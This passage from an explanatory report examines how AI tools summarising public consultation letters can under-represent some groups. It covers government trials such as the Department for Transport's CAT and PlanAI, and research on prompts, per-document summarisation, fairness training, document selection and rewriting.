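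One run of each version isn't enough. Suppose the summariser mentions the disabled residents' conditions in half of its runs, whatever the order of the letters. An officer who runs it once in each order will then have a 50 per cent chance of getting one summary with the conditions and one without, and could wrongly blame the order. With five runs in each order, chance alone produces a gap of three or more mentions in about 11 per cent of tests, and four or more in about 2 per cent. Five mentions against one is good evidence that the order matters, but four against two is not.

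Twenty summaries can reveal only large effects. Rickman used the records of 617 people to detect modest differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women. A council that finds no difference after swapping "Mrs" and "Mr" has ruled out only a large bias. None of the three checks would reveal that bus passengers' views are missing, because there are no letters from passengers to move, remove or alter.

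### How the Department for Transport tests its tool

The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Like Consult, CAT draws up a list of themes and then assigns them to responses. It uses Google's Gemini models. Several of its design choices correspond to the checks above. To find themes, CAT processes the responses several times, shuffling them each time so that none always comes first. When it assigns themes, it runs the model several times and keeps a label only if most runs assign it.

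Between those two stages, officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. In the department's worked example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives about 95 per cent confidence of seeing every main theme at least once, if there are 15 themes and each appears in at least 5 per cent of responses. The sample can miss rarer views, but CAT also searches all the responses for rare points that could matter to policy, which the department calls "golden insights". For consultations with fewer than 50 responses, officials read everything. An officer with 100 letters totalling 20,000 words should probably do the same, since most people can read that much in less than two hours.

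The Department for Transport tested CAT's list of themes in two ways. When researchers drew up their own themes without seeing CAT's, CAT found 124 of their 165, or 75 per cent. When officials started from CAT's list and corrected it, CAT had found 90 per cent of the final themes. As in the Consult evaluations, seeing the AI's answer first probably raised the agreement, though CAT's models also improved between some of the tests. A council that reads a summary and asks whether it seems right will have the same problem. It's safer to write down the main points of a few letters before looking at the AI's version.

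The department also tested whether CAT was less accurate for some groups of people. About 1,200 paid volunteers from Prolific, an online research panel, answered three questions, giving 3,612 answers. Human annotators and CAT assigned the same list of themes to each answer, and the researchers calculated an F1 score for how well the two matched. They then estimated how the score varied with each characteristic, holding the others constant:

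| Group | Compared with | Difference in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 and over | Under 30 | +0.02 |
| Disabled | Not disabled | +0.01 |
| English not main language | English main language | −0.01 |
| Black or Black British | White | +0.02 |
| Asian or Asian British | White | +0.03 |
| Mixed or multiple ethnic groups | White | +0.03 |

Only the differences for the Asian and mixed groups were statistically significant. They were small, in those groups' favour, and inconsistent when the researchers analysed the questions separately. Together, the characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, and the department concluded there was no evidence of systematic bias.

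This kind of test can detect whether a model misreads the way different people write, which swapping "Mrs" for "Mr" can't. But the people most likely to write differently were largely missing. Only 11 participants were 70 or over and only seven had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse, and people on an online panel are presumably comfortable writing on a computer. The annotators may also have misread some groups, in which case CAT could match them and still be unfair. The test also started from a list of themes that people had drawn up, so it can't show whether CAT overlooks some groups' concerns when it writes the list itself.

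### What the planning pilots learned

Councils in England have tried a different tool, PlanAI, to summarise comments on local plans, which set out where a district will allow building. The University of Liverpool developed it with Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the joint planning service of two councils. In the first trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that had taken officers 18.5 hours. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government then paid for five more planning authorities to try it, as its *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes.

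The 16 minutes left out most of the preparation. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the comments and rerunning the tool until the output was usable. Greenwich found that PlanAI had matched some of its 3,000 comments, which came from 600 respondents, to the wrong policies, and that overlapping policies made matching harder. Such errors can affect whose views a summary includes. If the tool files a wheelchair user's comment about parking under "cars" instead of "access", the summary on access will omit it. The ministry recommends clear policy names and a well-structured plan before the consultation starts.

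Some of PlanAI's first reports by theme didn't show how many people had raised each issue, so a complaint from three residents could look as common as one from 300, and the authorities had to adjust the tool. PlanAI also doesn't weight views. The project team considers this a strength, but MHCLG says councils must explain it to the people making the decision.

Greater Cambridge let people opt out of having AI summarise their comments. About 5 per cent did, and officers analysed those comments by hand. These respondents need their own row in the officer's table because people who distrust AI may share other opinions, which would also be missing from a report that left out their comments.

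Officers still have to compare the output with the comments. Professor Alexander Lord of the University of Liverpool, quoted in Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025), said that planners would still read each submission when responding and making decisions. A sample in Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* shows why by setting officers' summaries of five comments beside PlanAI's. The two summaries of a request for a bridge over a ditch are nearly identical. For another comment, the officer reported only a complaint that the plan included too little about improving Addenbrooke's Hospital. PlanAI left that out and listed five other criticisms, including doubts about the funding of a children's hospital. The two summaries would have given a councillor different ideas of what the writer wanted.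 The sample doesn't include the original comment, so readers can't tell which summary was closer to it.

According to Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *AI frequently asked questions*, PlanAI is meant to repeat the main points of comments without judging them, so its summaries won't fill gaps in the comments. But it can map the comments, so officers can see which areas few came from and approach people there next time. That should work well for a neighbourhood where nobody responded, but less well for bus passengers, who live all over the town.

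Greater Cambridge has also used a version that summarises each comment as the person submits it, so they can correct the summary before it reaches the council. A disabled resident would quickly notice if the summary left out their condition, and would know better than any council officer how to add it back.

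## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A resident who sees a summary of their own comment can correct it immediately, but a summary of a hundred letters is harder to correct. Researchers have tried changing the instruction, the writing process, the model's training, the choice of documents or the finished text. Most of their methods improve one measure of fairness but make something else worse, often by reducing the information that reaches the reader.

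### Asking for neutrality

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Lai and colleagues tried two versions on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, using 500 of the questions that come with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. One version was a brief request to be neutral, and the other was a definition of the three kinds of reporting with an instruction to balance them.

Both prompts slightly lowered the share of slanted facts in the answers, from 8 to 7 per cent for Llama and from 10 to 7 per cent for Qwen. Llama kept nearly all its other content, but Qwen's coverage of the shared and neutral facts fell by 9 to 11 percentage points. There was little sign that the models were filtering out slant. Only Qwen, when given the definitions, reproduced fewer slanted facts from all three sides, and those reductions of 2 to 5 points were within the margin of error.

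Lai and colleagues got a similar result without asking for neutrality. To imitate an ordinary web search, they put one extra passage on the topic before the three articles. Both models then reproduced fewer slanted facts from every side, by 1 to 6 points. Llama's coverage held steady and Qwen's fell by 4 points. Most of these differences are also within the margin of error, but adding one source may help as much as asking for neutrality.

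### Giving the model the numbers

A request for balance leaves the model to work out what balance means. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) made the request more concrete by telling models to count the positive and negative reviews first, then write a summary that reflected those numbers. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people often reason more accurately about frequencies ("ten patients in 100") than about abstract probabilities.

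They tested five models on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. Opinions were evenly divided between two sides in a third of the sets and split three to one in the rest. Counting worked best when combined with an instruction to think step by step. The table compares that combination with the step-by-step instruction alone. The gap score measures how far the mix of opinions in a summary is from the mix in its source, so a negative change means a fairer summary. The last column uses Zhang and colleagues' test for proportional shares.

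| Model | Change in gap score, reviews | Change in gap score, tweets | Review summaries that fail the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4.1 | +0.5 | 57% → 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.3 | −2.5 | 55% → 51% |
| GPT-4o | −0.2 | −0.8 | 55% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.4 | +0.7 | 56% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.0 | −5.3 | 58% → 56% |

Only GPT-4o mini improved clearly on both kinds of text. The smallest model got worse, and in an example from Huang and colleagues, it wrote the summary without doing the counting. More than half of the review summaries still failed the test. For tweets, the failure rate stayed close to two-thirds with every prompt, as it would if the models passed on every evenly divided set and failed on every lopsided one.

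A prompt that stated the true counts produced the fairest summaries. Huang and colleagues treat this as a theoretical upper limit because users rarely know the counts, though an officer who has tabulated the letters does.

Stating the mix of opinions in the prompt can make the writing worse, at least in small models. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, tested such a prompt on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The summaries became fairer on average, but an AI judge also compared them with the models' ordinary summaries on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. With the prompt, Gemma 2's summaries lost more often than they won, by 43 to 51 percentage points, Llama 3.1's by 15 to 24, and Mistral's by at most 6. Larger models may be less affected, but summaries made this way still need to be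 checked for readability and accuracy.

### An example prompt

For the road closure, the officer could write:

> Summarise the attached 100 letters. Seventy are from shopkeepers (50 of these are copies of one letter), 20 from cyclists and 10 from disabled residents. For each group, give the number of letters, the main view, any conditions and any disagreement within the group. State that bus passengers also use the road but sent no letters, and don't guess what they think. Use only the letters.

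The counts are the best-supported part of this prompt, based on Huang and colleagues' test. Tao and colleagues found that stricter instructions reduce unsupported additions, which is a reason to include the prompt's last sentence. Asking for each group's view in the same prompt is less certain to work, because an instruction to treat all speakers equally made no significant difference in the parliamentary study.

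None of these experiments tests the sentence about bus passengers. Lai and colleagues' questions always come with an article from each side, so no side is ever missing. But the sentence takes almost no effort to add, and the officer can quickly see whether the summary followed it.

### Reading each document separately

A system can also read the documents one at a time. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, describe a system modelled on a panel discussion. It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is law school worth it?" from about ten documents that disagree:

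1. Software picks out the passages in each document that are most relevant to the question. From these, the language model chooses a few topics, such as costs and jobs.
2. For each topic, the model acts as a moderator. It selects the documents with something to say and writes a question suited to each one.
3. The model then answers each question in a separate call, as the "speaker" for one document. It sees only passages from that document and lists the points they make for yes and for no.
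4. The points go into an outline arranged by topic, document and side, and the model writes the summary from the outline.

Balepur and colleagues tested the system with a version of GPT-4 from 2023. They measured how many of the documents a summary cited and how evenly the citations were divided. If p is the share of cited documents that favour yes, then

imbalance = p × log(2p) + (1 − p) × log(2(1 − p))

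This is 0 for an even split and grows as one side takes over. For 183 questions from a debate website, with summaries of three paragraphs, the results were:

| Method | Documents cited, whole summary | Documents cited, average paragraph | Imbalance, whole summary | Imbalance, average paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| One summary per document, then merged | 79% | 36% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
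| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.13 |

In ratings by 76 users, whole summaries from MoDS also scored higher for balance, at about 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.5 for those from a single prompt. The difference was larger for individual paragraphs, at about 3.9 against 2.7. The users found the two kinds of summary about equally readable.

Most of the gain seems to come from processing the documents separately. When Balepur and colleagues put passages from all the documents into one prompt, the share of documents represented under each topic of the outline fell from nearly 80 per cent to below 50. Leaving out the tailored questions lowered the share by only 2 to 5 points. Letting every document contribute to every topic, with no selection by the moderator, raised it slightly. The parliamentary study also supports separate processing, since the gaps between speakers narrowed when each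 speech was summarised first.

The system takes more computing time because, with ten documents and three topics, it may call the model more than 30 times instead of once. It also puts about one point in five on the wrong side of the question, and a citation shows only that a document contributed something. A council could use a simpler version by summarising each group's letters separately and then asking for a combined summary. In the table, that approach achieves much of the improvement for whole summaries but less for individual paragraphs.

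### Training a model to be fair

Preference training adjusts a model towards the better answer in each of many pairs, so the outcome depends on what counts as better. When Lai and colleagues favoured answers with fewer slanted facts, the slanted share fell to a third of its former level for Llama and a quarter for Qwen. But coverage of the shared and neutral facts also fell, from 45 to 23 per cent for Llama and from 54 to 21 per cent for Qwen. Because an answer with very few facts also has very few slanted ones, the training encouraged the models to leave facts out.

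The correction probably didn't teach the models to recognise slant. By Lai and colleagues' other measure, both models reproduced a larger share of each side's slanted facts than before. A shorter answer with a smaller slanted share should contain fewer slanted facts, so the two measures are hard to reconcile, and the loss of coverage is the firmer result.

FairPO, a training method by Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, has a different goal. It chooses the pairs using Equal Coverage, a measure all three had helped to devise, which compares how well a summary reflects the documents from each group. The model first summarises a set of documents, and software identifies the groups that get the most and the least attention. The model then summarises the set twice more, once without some of the documents from the group that got the most attention and once without some from the group that got the least.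 Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the example to follow and the one with the worst becomes the example to avoid.

FairPO also corrects for groups that the model neglects in summary after summary. For each group, an example to follow gets the weight

w = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

and the software averages these weights over the groups. O and U measure how strongly recent summaries have over- and underrepresented the group, C is positive if this summary gives the group extra attention, and τ is a constant. Suppose U is twice O, so the model usually neglects the group. With C/τ at 1, the summary gets a weight of 1.33 and influences the model more. With C/τ at −1, it gets only 0.67.

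On product reviews and two collections of tweets, FairPO cut the three small models' consistent tilt towards particular groups, measured by Coverage Parity, by 62 to 73 per cent. Their average Equal Coverage score, which measures how evenly individual summaries cover the groups, improved by only 12 to 21 per cent, so individual summaries remained nearly as uneven as before. An AI judge found no loss of quality. When people compared 30 pairs of summaries for fairness, they preferred FairPO's in 18 and those from ordinary preference training with the same goal in nine.

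Li and colleagues needed access to the models' weights, as well as 1,000 labelled sets of documents for each type of text. A developer would have to do this, since a council can't retrain a commercial chatbot.

### Choosing fairer documents

When an AI finds its own sources, a correction can change which documents it reads. Xiao and colleagues' method instead adjusts an estimate after the search. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first measured how much each document in the prompt sways a model's choice between two answers. They found that a simple sum predicts the result well in most cases:

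predicted lean = b + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …

Here b is roughly the model's own lean, E₁ is the lean of the first document, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and w₁ is how much the model relies on whichever document comes first. Suppose b is −0.2, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 0.3. A right-leaning document (1) followed by a left-leaning one (−1) gives −0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0. Reversing the order gives −0.4.

Their algorithm, FARO, then looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted lean, averaged over all the questions, within 0.1 of zero. The political test had 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. In the gender test, models chose between a man and a woman from history who had the same occupation, and −1 means always choosing the man. With three documents per question, the results were:

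| Model | Political lean | Relevance kept | Gender lean | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 → −0.06 | 1.00 | −0.76 → −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.18 → −0.14 | 1.00 | −0.47 → −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.36 → 0.04 | 0.91 | −0.62 → −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.47 → 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.65 → −0.08 | 0.84 |

A relevance of 1 means the algorithm chose the most relevant of the 20 candidate documents, and 0 means it chose the least relevant. The gender correction usually reduced relevance more because about three-quarters of the biographies in the collection were of men, which left fewer good documents about women to choose from. With five documents, three of the four models missed the gender target.

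Gemma's political lean barely changed. The algorithm kept the most relevant documents, presumably because the formula predicted that the lean was already acceptable. Gemma also refused to answer about a quarter of the political questions, and a refusal counts as no lean.

The method suits a system that must choose between two equally good answers, but it could make a summary misleading. Qwen leaned strongly left without any documents, at −0.80, so FARO had to give it extra right-leaning documents to bring its answers to the centre. A summary of those documents would misrepresent what a fair search had found. The target also applies to the average over all the questions, so half the answers could lean left and half right without any single answer being balanced. Zhao and colleagues tested choices between two options, not summaries.

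### Rewriting the finished text

An editor who notices slant in a finished summary may ask an AI to remove it. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested how well this works on 60 short news articles. A language model reframed each article in three ways without changing its facts: adding loaded words, changing who was the subject of a sentence, and rearranging the information. It used each method at three strengths, which produced 540 articles with a record of every edit. Liu then asked recent versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi to identify the framing in each article and rewrite the article with as little framing as possible.

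The rewrites mostly kept the facts but reversed only 4 to 7 per cent of the edits. Models hardly did better when they correctly identified both the type of framing and whom it favoured, reversing only 75 of 1,052 such edits, or 7 per cent. They reversed changes to the order of information least often, in 1 to 4 per cent of cases. Making the models reason for longer did not consistently improve the results.

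The test is strict, because the models never saw the original article. An article can have more than one fair order, and a model can't know which one the journalist used. The missing original is a weaker explanation for the low rate for loaded words, 4 to 8 per cent, although some rewrites may have softened a word in ways the scoring didn't count as a reversal. The models also raised false alarms. Kimi was the best at recognising framing, but it found a problem in 75 per cent of the articles that nobody had reframed.

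A smooth and accurate rewrite is therefore weak evidence to an editor that the slant is gone. Liu could detect the remaining framing by comparing each rewrite with a record of the changes. A council has no such record, but it can compare the rewrite with the letters.

### Fixing one bias and worsening another

Alessa and colleagues compared 18 corrections, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking. The summary methods ranged from prompts to changing the probabilities of words as the model writes. The researchers ran all 15 on three small models, using product reviews and news interviews. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B on reviews:

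| Method | Summaries that changed the sentiment | Summaries that favoured the opening |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Prompt to be unbiased and cover everything | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Separate summaries of the beginning, middle and end | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Shuffling the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Making negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |

No method in the table improved both measures. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and kind of text, 89 made summaries favour the opening more often. The exception was a method that adjusts how predictable the writing is, used with Phi-3 on reviews.

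This result probably reflects the measure as much as the methods. Shuffling the sentences hides their original order from a model, yet its summaries still resembled the original opening more than the middle. Openings may contain more of what belongs in a summary. If so, a fuller summary could score worse because it includes more of that content, and most of the methods did make summaries resemble every part of the source more closely.

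The effect on sentiment depended on the model. On reviews, all 15 methods reduced sentiment changes for Phi-3, which started with the highest rate, but increased them for Llama 3.2 3B. A correction that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

### Views that no correction can add

These methods redistribute attention among the views in the material, and some work only for views that make up a minimum share of it. FairPO checks whether a group is over- or underrepresented only if the group accounts for more than a tenth of the documents. If 10 of 100 letters came from disabled residents, they would be left out of that check.

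If a council relaxes the grounding rule so that the summary can include bus passengers' likely objections, the summary may also include unsupported claims about shops in other towns. The council can instead keep the rule for the summary and ask for a separate list of missing arguments, which it can then put to passengers as questions.

### When balance misleads

When the evidence favours one side, a correction that aims for balance can produce false balance. Balepur and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their system to questions where both answers are equally valid, which excludes questions like "Is the earth flat?" Zhao and colleagues also chose questions with two equally plausible answers, so the good results in both studies don't show that the methods are safe for questions where one answer is better supported.

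Suppose the council has ten studies of similar road closures. Nine careful ones find no lasting loss of trade, and one small survey finds a large loss. A summary that cited one study from each side would score a perfect 0 for imbalance, but it would hide the weight of the evidence. Balepur and colleagues also measure how closely the citations match the split in the documents. In their data the larger side had only about 62 to 65 per cent of the documents, so a summary could do well on both measures, which it couldn't do with a split of nine to one.

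Matching the split isn't always right either. If a traders' association commissioned nine poor surveys and a university carried out one good study, the count would favour the surveys. Copying the counts from the letters has a similar weakness, because it gives the most weight to whoever organises the largest campaign. None of these methods accounts for the quality of the evidence.

### What the person supplying the material can do now

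The table ranks the options by strength of evidence, starting with the strongest:

| Action | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise each group's documents separately, then combine the summaries | Better coverage in the tests by Balepur and colleagues and in the parliamentary study | More time and computing, and another step to check |
| State the true counts in the prompt | The fairest prompt in Huang and colleagues' test | Worse writing in some small models, and more weight for campaigns |
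| Ask the model to count the views first | Clear gains on both kinds of text for one model in five | The model may miscount or skip the step |
| Ask for neutrality | Small and inconsistent effects in the tests by Lai and colleagues and Alessa and colleagues | Some models leave out more facts |
| Ask an AI to remove slant from the finished text | At most 7 per cent of edits reversed in Liu's test | Slant that survives in a text that looks corrected |

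The first two actions work well together because the table of parties already contains the groups and counts. Most of these results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so comparing a few summaries with and without the correction can help show whether it works on the model in use.

Getting material from a missing party can't be placed in this ranking because no experiment here compares it with the other options, but none of those options can replace it.
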